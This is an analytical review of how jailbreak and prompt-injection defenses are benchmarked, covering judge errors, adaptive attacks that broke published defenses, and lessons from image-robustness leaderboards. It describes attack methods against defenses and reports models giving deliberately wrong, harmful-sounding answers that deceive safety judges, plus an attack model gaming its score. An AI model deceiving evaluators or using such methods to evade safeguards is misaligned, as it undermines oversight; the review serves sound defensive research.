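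The judge for at least one current leaderboard also misses harmful responses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared FAR.AI's judge with human labels on 600 attempts. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the harmful responses. Its miss rate was 33% for biology and 11.4% for cyberattacks. The leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in a field. Unless the team corrects for the misses, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% and not count as universal. The leaderboard could therefore understate how vulnerable models are in biology compared with cybersecurity.

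### Answers that only look harmful

A response can comply with a harmful request and still be useless. Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT around this problem in 2024, after trying to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for translating requests to GPT-4 into Scots Gaelic. Most of the answers they got were vacuous or incoherent. Their judge calculates a score for each response:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

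"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge gives the response two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing, and converts each to a scale from 0 to 1. If the response is not a refusal, its score is the average of the two, so ratings of 4 and 2 give (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5. A willing but empty answer scores 0, the same as a refusal.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" validated its judge against human ratings of 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks, using the median rating from five paid labelers for each response. Matching refusal phrases overestimated harm by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier were both within 0.03 of the human average. Phrase matching also tended to reverse the human ranking of the jailbreaks, with a correlation of −0.39, compared with 0.90 for the small StrongREJECT model.

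In Schwinn's audit two years later, people rejected most of the small StrongREJECT model's flags. A judge can have almost no average error over a whole dataset and still be unreliable on the responses it flags, particularly when those come from attacks that make thousands of attempts.

Souly and colleagues also found that some answers are empty because the jailbreak itself makes the model less able to answer well. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. These jailbreaks also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions. For instance, hiding a request in a cipher may get it past the safety training but also make the model's answer worse.

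Whether it is an error to count an empty answer as a successful attack depends on what the ranking is meant to measure. Under HarmBench's criteria, an attack succeeds even if the model tries to help and fails. If the goal is to keep useful help from attackers, counting empty answers makes a defense look worse than it is. If a ranking combines results from judges that count empty answers and judges that do not, it penalizes the defenses tested with the first kind.

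False answers are harder to detect than empty ones because they can be detailed and convincing. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) describes models that, after reinforcement learning had removed their safeguards, pretended to comply whether or not they could do what the user asked. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are deliberately wrong. These answers misled every judge tested that reads only the model's output. More capable models were better at this deception, though the tendency to deceive varied unpredictably even within one model family.

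If a judge counts such answers as successes, a model that gives attackers useless instructions ranks below one that refuses, although neither helps the attacker. Human labels don't necessarily solve this. Schwinn's labelers, for example, ignored whether instructions would work, and checking would often have required an expert. Panfilov and colleagues could reliably detect the deception from the models' internal activity, but an outside tester usually can't see that activity in a commercial model.

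Defenses can change a model's responses in similar ways. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models using detectors that read the models' internal activity. The main versions it selected explicitly refused at most 1% of the time. Instead, their responses shifted toward changes of subject, answers that appeared to help but contained no usable instructions, and disrupted text. A judge that looks for refusal phrases would count nearly all of these as successful attacks, which would put the defense near the bottom of a leaderboard. Better judges might recognize them as failed attacks, but Schwinn and colleagues tested no defenses, and they suspect that judges would do even worse on such disrupted text.

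## Near-zero results tested again with attacks adapted to the defense

Even a perfect judge can't show how a defense would hold up against attacks that nobody tried. To find out, researchers have to attack it again with methods adapted to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did this for 12 published defenses. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally been reported with attack success rates near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, later published the study at USENIX Security 2026.

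Only two of the 12 defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks. The team tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim of a prompt injection. The two problems have much in common, and researchers use attack success rates for both, but most of this evidence comes from tests of prompt injection.

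### How the retests worked

For each defense, the team chose the automated attack it expected to work best. One kind used reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from the results of earlier tries. It had 32 sessions of five tries per request. Another kind searched for better versions of earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per scenario. The team also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

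Nasr and colleagues tested the jailbreak defenses with HarmBench's requests and most of the other defenses with 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated office and travel tasks. AgentDojo's software checks whether the agent carried out the planted instruction, such as sending an email. The researchers also verified the successful attacks by hand, which was sensible because one of their attacking models had learned to get a high score without beating the defense.

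The table compares earlier rates with the new ones. The earlier rates for RPO and Circuit Breakers come from the papers that introduced those defenses. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Circuit Breakers.

| Defense | Benchmark | Earlier rate | Rate with an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | AgentDojo | as low as 1% | above 95% |
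| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | AgentDojo | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign (trains the model to ignore planted instructions) | AgentDojo | 2% | 96% |
| RPO (adds an optimized string to the prompt) | HarmBench | 32.5% (PAIR on Vicuna) | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (disrupts harmful output) | HarmBench | 3.8% (average of ten tests on Llama 3) | 100% |

Two other defenses held up slightly better. PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, let through 71% of attacks. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

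As a group, human contestants did even better than the search program. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the contestants, since up to several hundred people worked on a scenario and the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

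### Three explanations for a collapsed score

A near-zero rate can collapse for at least three reasons:

- Overfitting: the designers tuned the defense on the suite's attacks, so it stops those attacks and few others.
- Weak attacks: the suite's attacks rarely work on any model, so even a useless defense gets a low rate.
- Missed successes: the original attacks worked, but the judge failed to count them.

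To separate overfitting from weak attacks, we need to know how often each attack works when there is no defense. Nasr and colleagues provide this for AgentDojo. In each cell below, the first number is the success rate of one of the benchmark's static attacks, and the second is the rate for the search:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 35% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
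| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 25% → 100% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% → 90% | 31% → 94% | 0% → 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% → 94% | 35% → 99% | 0% → 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% → 90% | 33% → 82% | 0% → 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% → 71% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 49% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 71% |
| Meta SecAlign | – | 5% → 96% | – |

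The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so a weak attack is enough to explain every zero in that column. A leaderboard based on that column would rank all eight entries, including the undefended model, as tied for first.

On the other two models, the static attack worked about a third of the time without a defense, so a low rate with a defense can be credited to the defense. PIGuard stopped nearly all of these attacks, but Spotlighting stopped very few. The "as low as 1%" for Spotlighting seems to come from a test that added it to Meta SecAlign, which had a rate of only 5% by itself. The rise from 1% to above 95% therefore exaggerates how well Spotlighting did against the static attack. The "above 95%" also leaves out GPT-5 Mini, where the search succeeded only 47% of the time.

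Nasr and colleagues write that defenses with near-zero rates on public benchmarks are "often among the easiest to break" with new attacks. This table gives that claim little support. PIGuard had the lowest static rate on Llama and tied for the lowest on Gemini, and it also had the lowest search rate on both. Other defenses did change rank. On Llama, Model Armor had the second-highest static rate of the eight defenses but the second-lowest search rate. In this small set, the static test was much more misleading about how safe the defenses were than about which one was best.

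PIGuard's lead also had a price. Gemini completed 74% of its ordinary tasks with no defense but only 39% with PIGuard.

Meta SecAlign shows why overfitting is hard to pin down. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained it on general-purpose instructions with simple commands planted in the accompanying data, not on AgentDojo. They then tested the defended version of Llama 3.3 70B on several benchmarks:

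| Benchmark | No defense | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0.5% |
| AlpacaFarm | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| SEP | 99.7% | 4.0% |

The AgentDojo result is not very impressive, because those attacks usually failed even on the undefended model. But the SEP attacks almost always worked on that model, so weak attacks can't explain the 4.0%. Tuning on one suite can't easily explain it either, since the training data came from none of these benchmarks. Meta SecAlign seems to have learned to resist simple planted commands in general, but not commands that an attacker keeps revising. More suites of simple static attacks would not have exposed this problem. In a revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that strong adaptive attacks still work and describe their method as an initial step.

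RPO, which leads Wizwand's PAIR ranking, is closer to a case of ordinary overfitting. Its designers tested it on the attacks they had optimized it against, and it helped much less on HarmBench. But the 98% attack success rate doesn't prove that overfitting caused the defense to fail. Nasr and colleagues didn't publish a rate for the same attack on the undefended model, so the attack may have been strong enough to break almost any defense.

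Nasr's comparison changes both the attack's familiarity and its strength, because the search was far stronger than the static attack. A cleaner test for overfitting would use a new static attack about as strong as the suite's. Suppose the suite's attack works 35% of the time with no defense and 5% of the time with one. If the new attack also works 35% of the time with no defense but 30% of the time with the defense, the defense has probably overfitted. If the new attack drops to 5% as well, the defense can handle weak attacks in general.

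Missed successes probably don't explain the AgentDojo results. The software checks the agent's actions, which are much easier to judge than whether a text is harmful. The check sometimes failed, and people had to settle contestants' appeals, but it would have had to miss nearly every success to record a 96% success rate as 2%. This explanation is harder to rule out on HarmBench, where a classifier judges text. Testing it there would require relabeling the original responses, because a new attack produces different ones.

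### Circuit Breakers from 2024 to 2025

Circuit Breakers has the longest record of retests among the 12 defenses. Many defenses learn from examples of attacks, but Zou and colleagues trained theirs on harmful text instead. They reasoned that a model has to represent harmful content internally before it can write it, whatever prompt led it there. The training minimizes this quantity:

L = c_s · max(0, cos(h_s, h′_s)) + c_r · ‖h_r − h′_r‖

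Here h is the original model's internal activity and h′ is the activity of the model being trained. The subscripts s and r mark harmful and ordinary text. The first term pushes the activity on harmful text away from its original direction, which makes the output break down or turn into a refusal. The second term keeps the activity on ordinary text close to the original. The weights c_s and c_r set how much each term counts.

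In the original tests on HarmBench, this reduced the success rate of every attack:

| Attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 93.4% → 0.0% | 3.7% → 0.0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% → 23.3% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% → 11.2% | 44.5% → 2.5% |
| Attack on input embeddings | 92.1% → 15.7% | 80.4% → 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |

AutoDAN's zero on Mistral is stronger evidence for the defense than its zero on Llama 3. Without the defense, the attack rarely worked on Llama 3 but worked almost every time on Mistral, so a weak attack can't explain the improvement on Mistral. Successful attacks wrongly scored as failures are also an unlikely explanation, because Zou and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts by hand.

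The team risked some overfitting by choosing its settings using static attacks on HarmBench's validation requests, which HarmBench's rules allow. The protection also depended on the topics in the training text. In a separate experiment, a model trained only on examples of cybercrime had an attack success rate of 4.4% for cybercrime and 80.1% for misinformation. A defense like this can therefore fit a test suite's range of topics without being trained on its attacks.

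The first retest came in July 2024, within weeks of the original paper. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made a few simple changes to the attack on input embeddings, the numbers a model converts text into. The success rate rose from 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3 to 100% on both. An attacker needs a copy of the model for this and can't do it by typing a prompt. Zou and colleagues had already called this kind of attack unrealistically strong, and Schwinn and Geisler agreed it was unrealistic for closed models. Their attack also reached 100% on other models, so the result shows that the original test was too weak, but not that Circuit Breakers was worse than its rivals.

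That same month, *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Circuit Breakers raised the refusal rate from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that are likely to trigger refusals. Zou and colleagues had measured a much smaller increase, from 2.2% to 6.2%, on WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Both results can be correct, because most real conversations contain nothing that sounds dangerous. But they suggest that Circuit Breakers gets part of its low attack success rate by refusing anything that resembles a harmful request. The post also found the model moderately vulnerable to a variation on the paper's attacks and highly vulnerable to a new attack that used the model's internal activity.

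Dan Hendrycks, one of the paper's authors, had already responded, posting as Dan H, to a prediction that people would easily find reliable jailbreaks. He said the team had never claimed to have solved the problem and had itself found a jailbreak by hand after about a week. He thought that breaking the model was "genuinely harder now" and that people known for jailbreaking had struggled with it. Despite the July retest, the version of *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* published at NeurIPS 2024 still claimed protection against attacks on embeddings.

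There is some independent evidence that the defense makes attacks harder. John Hughes, who studied attacks that make thousands of random changes to a prompt, wrote that Circuit Breakers slightly changed how fast the success rate grew with more tries. He cited another defense that lowered the starting rate but left the growth the same. His claim was cautious ("a bit"), but a change in growth matters more as attackers make more attempts.

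Nasr and colleagues then reached 100% on HarmBench in 2025 with attacks written as ordinary text. This only partly answers the objection that the embedding attack was unrealistic, because their attacker still used the model's probabilities for particular words, which many commercial services don't reveal. As with RPO, they published no matching rate for the undefended model. So a persistent attacker can break Circuit Breakers, but without that rate we can't tell how much extra work the defense causes.

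*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) later retested another defense based on a model's internal activity, using attacks adapted to that defense. It states that such testing has become a prerequisite for credible safety claims.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power, following a rule from cryptography that dates to 1883. They wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort it took. Someone choosing a filter for a customer-service chatbot may reasonably care more about effort. Years earlier, researchers had reached conclusions similar to those of Nasr and colleagues about defenses for image classifiers.

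The attackers had unusual advantages. The reinforcement-learning program received the description of each defense's method from the original paper, and the search program had access to a filter's confidence score for detecting an attack. An ordinary user would have neither. But inside knowledge can't explain most of the successes. MELON failed 76% of the time against a search that used no information about it, and the contestants didn't know which defense they faced, or whether there was one.

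The objection about budgets is weaker than the limit of 800 tries suggests. When the search succeeded, the median number of tries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defense. Defenses raised this number from 14 on undefended Llama to 37 with Meta SecAlign and 45 with PIGuard. A program can easily make 45 tries, but a service might suspend the attacker's account after a few suspicious messages, which AgentDojo doesn't simulate.

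The choice of defenses matters more for any general conclusion. Nasr and colleagues picked 12 that covered a wide range of techniques, so we can't use the results to estimate what share of all defenses would fail. They also left out the kind of defense most likely to survive, in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside material, because the attacks would be guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. They note that such systems suit only some tasks and make agents less useful.

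*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a possible exception. It tested Progent, which sits outside the model and restricts the actions an agent may take. A standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive one only 2.6%. However, the adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, and an attacker could always use the standard one instead. An adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one is probably not the best available, so 2.6% is not an upper limit on the risk, just as a standard attack's result would not be. In one of the three applications, the undefended agent already resisted every attack, so Progent's success there was uninformative.

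A defense that fails against a determined attacker can still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, though not as the only protection. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first version of Anthropic's filters cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The filters also increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. People in a bounty program found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many requests, but an attacker without it would have found Claude much harder to misuse.

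*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests at the UK AI Security Institute in which every leading model proved vulnerable. For some models, though, the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A success rate measured with no limit on effort would not show this progress, which is one reason some newer leaderboards measure the effort an attack takes or invite live attackers.

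Nasr and colleagues warn that their results shouldn't be used to rank the defenses, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. The competition shows how misleading such a ranking could be. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 23.8% with PromptGuard, and the rate was higher with PromptGuard on five of the six models. The filter probably didn't make the attacks easier. The competition offered prizes for the shortest successful prompt, so people who had found a successful prompt had a reason to keep submitting variations, each of which could add another success. With MELON, the rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 5.8% to 0.0%, which would put MELON at the top of a leaderboard. But the contestants beat every challenge, so the 0.0% was presumably rounded down and includes at least one successful attack.

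## Test reuse, saturation and robustness rankings in older benchmarks

Before anyone ranked jailbreak defenses, many promising results on defending image classifiers had failed to hold up. An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. An attacker can often make it choose a wrong label by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *RobustBench* (2020), by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, explained that it was still often unclear which defenses worked, even after more than 3,000 papers on the subject, and presented a leaderboard meant to settle the question.

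### RobustBench and AutoAttack

RobustBench ranks defenses by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly no matter which of the allowed changes an attacker makes. On the main leaderboard, which uses the small photographs in CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Computing robust accuracy exactly would require showing that no allowed change causes an error, which is rarely feasible. Testers therefore run attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors.

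The standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous attacks failed on. Three follow the classifier's gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the output. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses only the classifier's output. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

Counting this way would also help with jailbreaks. In JailbreakBench's first results for Vicuna, four attacks had success rates of 17%, 0%, 1% and 24% against Erase-and-Check, so the share of requests that at least one attack broke must be between 24% and 42%. That share is at least 73% for SmoothLLM and at least 90% for the perplexity filter. Erase-and-Check therefore ranks first, at least for those replayed prompts, without anyone having to pick an attack or average over them.

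RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on authors' figures. A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the model. If another attack does better than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows that result in a separate column. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, but too few people submitted them.

The maintainers also exclude three kinds of defense:

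- classifiers whose gradients are zero, for example because they round the input, so that gradient attacks get no sense of direction
- classifiers that make random choices while processing an image
- classifiers that solve an optimization problem for each image, which makes gradients very hard to compute

Croce and colleagues argue that such designs often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much safer. Testing them properly requires a hand-built attack for each one. The researchers admit that the exclusions could bias the leaderboard, but they prefer reliable scores to a complete list.

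A jailbreak leaderboard with the same rules would have to exclude SmoothLLM, which alters prompts at random. There is also a security argument for excluding it, since *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that randomness can make a defense more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. The paper recommends avoiding randomness where possible.

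AutoAttack can be too weak even against permitted defenses. Xiao and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% for a defense that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one lowered it to 7.4%. The sign of a problem was that Square Attack had broken many images that the gradient attacks had missed, although it uses less information. RobustBench now flags any entry for which Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 percentage points.

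Limited evidence suggests that authors did not fit their defenses to AutoAttack. If they had, a different attack should do noticeably better against the leading defenses. In 2021, the designers of the top three CIFAR-10 entries had added another attack to AutoAttack, and it lowered their scores by at most 0.06 points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested top models with an attack called BETA and got almost the same results as with AutoAttack. Both extra attacks also follow gradients, so they might miss the same weaknesses as AutoAttack.

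*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects instead that AutoAttack alters images enough for a simple detector to catch nearly all of them. This objection concerns the choice of attack and has little bearing on overfitting. AutoAttack was still RobustBench's standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

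The scores look very different from those on jailbreak rankings. The leader in 2021 had a robust accuracy of about 67%, so it misclassified about a third of the images under AutoAttack. The top entries all used versions of adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this method as still robust in tests, though it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. With a strong standard attack, the leaderboard thus left much room for improvement, and its leading method has held up.

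### Adaptive tests that were too weak

RobustBench invites adaptive attacks because automated ones miss things, but an adaptive attack can miss things too. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took 13 defenses from three leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them. Most of the original papers had already included an adaptive attack. Here are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

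| Defense | Accuracy before the new attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the strongest signals (Xiao and colleagues) | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net (drops random pixels and rebuilds the image) | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Classifier with a detector for each class | 30% | 11% |

The original attacks mostly failed for ordinary reasons. ME-Net's designers had computed gradients for one random choice of pixels at a time, and averaging over 40 choices made the attack much more effective. ME-Net combined with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone. The original attack on the class detectors tried to fool every detector when it needed to fool only one, although the designers "seemed to have done everything right". In another paper, the attack code left out a standard step.

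Adaptive testing had spread quickly before this. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defenses tested adaptively at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The first two figures come from earlier reviews of about ten defenses each, so they are better evidence of a trend than of precise rates. Tramèr and colleagues note that at least two of their own 13 defenses had no adaptive test. They chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they reported every defense they had selected.

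A leaderboard column recording whether researchers ran an adaptive attack wouldn't solve the problem, because many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without changing it to fit their own. Tramèr and colleagues give an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but still isn't robust. They conclude that no automated tool can test every defense thoroughly. AutoAttack had covered four of the 13 defenses, and against two of those it only partly succeeded where the handmade attacks succeeded completely.

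### What happens when everyone reuses a test

The older benchmarks look healthier on the question of test reuse. Suppose researchers score k methods on n test items, having fixed all the methods in advance. The chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% gives the largest error that the formula allows for:

| Test items | 1 method | 50 methods | 1,000 methods |
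|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 19.5 points | 23.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 1.9 points | 2.3 points |

These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller. The size of the test matters far more than the number of methods. But the formula no longer holds once authors use each score to decide what to try next, as they do on a leaderboard. They can then unintentionally adapt their methods to chance features of the test set.

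*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a simple protection. The host compares each new submission with the same team's previous best. If the new score is better by a set margin, the host publishes it, rounded. Otherwise the host repeats the old score, so the team learns nothing from small fluctuations. The possible error grows at most with the cube root of log k, where k is the number of submissions, compared with √k for the method then common in competitions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √k by 10 but the cube root of log k by only about 1.26.

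The Ladder works only if the host controls access to the answers, but developers of a jailbreak defense can download the requests and run the judge themselves as often as they like.

In practice, reuse has done surprisingly little damage even without the Ladder. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Researchers had tuned models on both for almost a decade. The team drew images from the original sources, followed the original labeling instructions and then ran old and new models on the result. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order barely changed. These are some of the ImageNet results:

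| Model | Old images | New images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, later gains should have been smaller on the new ones.

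Recht and colleagues think the scores fell because the new images were slightly harder. They had asked at least ten people whether each candidate image belonged to its class. When they chose the images with the most votes, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old test. When they chose images with votes similar to those of the old images, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test. All of these images had correct labels, yet this seemingly minor choice shifted the scores by about 14 points. The experiment doesn't rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, but that would not change the ranking.

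*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Contestants see their scores on a public part of the test data while a competition runs, and a hidden part decides the winner. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the public and hidden scores nearly always matched closely. Among the top 10% of submissions, the gaps were a little larger but typically still under one point. The exceptions had unusual data. In one, the organizers hadn't split the data randomly. Another had only 90 items in the public part, and a third had about 4,000 items from just seven people.

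*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that its authors were "deeply surprised" by these findings. Newer work on a related problem is more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for a model's best settings and found no harm from excessive tuning in about 60% of them, but some harm in the rest.

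### Why jailbreak suites may be different

The ImageNet and Kaggle studies are the strongest evidence against the claim that defense authors overfit to jailbreak suites. If ten years of tuning on the same photographs left the ranking almost unchanged, two or three years of tuning on the same harmful requests might not change defense rankings much either. But jailbreak suites lack several features that may have protected the older benchmarks.

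JailbreakBench has 100 requests, far fewer than the tens of thousands of images in the old ImageNet test. It is closer in size to one of Kaggle's problem cases, which had 90 items.

Contestants on Kaggle also didn't know the right answers. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a finding that reuse does less harm when each item has many possible labels, because there is more to guess. Developers of jailbreak defenses have nothing to guess, because the right response to every harmful request is not to comply. Many of the attack prompts are public too, so a filter that blocks messages containing their stock phrases could reach a 0% attack success rate without any feedback from a leaderboard.

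Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may have been choosing among fairly similar models, which limits how much they can overfit. Developers of jailbreak defenses have more freedom because they can use almost any filter, including a very narrow one.

Jailbreak tests differ from the image benchmarks in the reuse studies mainly because an attacker chooses the inputs. In those studies, a good score on old images predicts a good score on new images from the same source. Similarly, a filter that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would get through a new random sample of 100 prompts without a failure about 90% of the time (0.999^100). But an attacker who finds a prompt that works can send it every time.

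Image classifiers kept their ranking on new photographs, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an adversary can often reduce a model with better-than-human accuracy to the level of random guessing.

Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on other versions of CIFAR-10 and found that defenses with higher robust accuracy on the original images tended to have higher robust accuracy on the other versions too. This is some evidence that a ranking of defenses can carry over to new images when the attack adapts to each model and the permitted changes to the images stay the same. It doesn't show whether the ranking would carry over to a new kind of attack.

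### Saturated benchmarks

A ranking can also stop being useful because the top scores are too close together. Ott and colleagues described such plateaus in 2022 but gave no numerical test for them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) supplies one. It defines a benchmark as saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level that seems attainable, and as stagnant if they are indistinguishable but score low.

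Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of their difference. S is close to 1 when the gap between the scores is small compared with SE. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the team calculates SE as if a test with n items had only √n items.

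Of 60 widely used text benchmarks for language models, 29 had a saturation index (S) of at least 0.7, which the team counts as high, and 14 of those reached 0.9. High saturation was found in 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend in the index wasn't statistically significant by itself.

The count of 29 depends on the settings. When the team changed how test size enters the formula, about four-fifths of the benchmarks moved to a different category, mostly a neighboring one, although their order stayed similar. For example, suppose the best defense in a jailbreak ranking blocks all 100 requests and the fifth best blocks 98. The index is 0.82 (high) if the formula uses the square root of the test size and 0.13 (low) if it uses the test size itself. If all five top defenses block every request, the index is 1 with either formula.

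Keeping the test set hidden made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The result also isn't direct evidence about overfitting, because a hidden test can stop authors from tuning to its items and still saturate as models improve.

Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the formula calculates saturation. Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger or harder tests, regular updates, published error bars and a plan for retiring a benchmark once it stops separating the leaders.

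They stress that saturation can be good news because it may mean that models have mastered the task, but that reading is risky for jailbreak defenses. Many leaders on Wizwand's rankings have the best possible score, yet Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defenses they retested that had near-zero attack success rates. Top scores on a static suite can converge because the attacks are old, even when the defenses differ greatly against new ones.

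### Why there is no AutoAttack for jailbreaks

An obvious remedy would be to copy RobustBench and build a strong standard attack for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, explain why this is hard:

| | Image classifier | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A wrong label | Harmful text, which someone has to judge |
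| What the attacker may do | Change each pixel by a small fixed amount | Send any text |
| How to search for attacks | Follow the gradients | Try combinations of words, with gradients of little help |
| Where the best attacks come from | Automated search | Often people |
| What testers can inspect | Usually the whole model | Often only a service that may change without notice |

The limit on pixel changes is artificial, since real attackers needn't respect it, but it gives everyone the same problem to solve. Jailbreaks have no natural equivalent of this limit. Even counting every prompt that leads to harmful text as an attack doesn't work, because a user could ask the model to repeat a harmful passage.

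The judge adds a problem that image benchmarks don't have. An earlier version of *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* describes a defense that runs the benchmark's judge on each response and blocks whatever the judge flags. This defense would get a perfect score no matter how much harm the judge missed. For this reason, JailbreakBench bars submissions from using its judge, but an aggregator that copies results from papers has no such rule.

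Rando and colleagues consider several objections. One is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent, because a model must never give certain answers, whereas an image classifier has to keep recognizing cats. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Another is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see little progress against the strongest ones.

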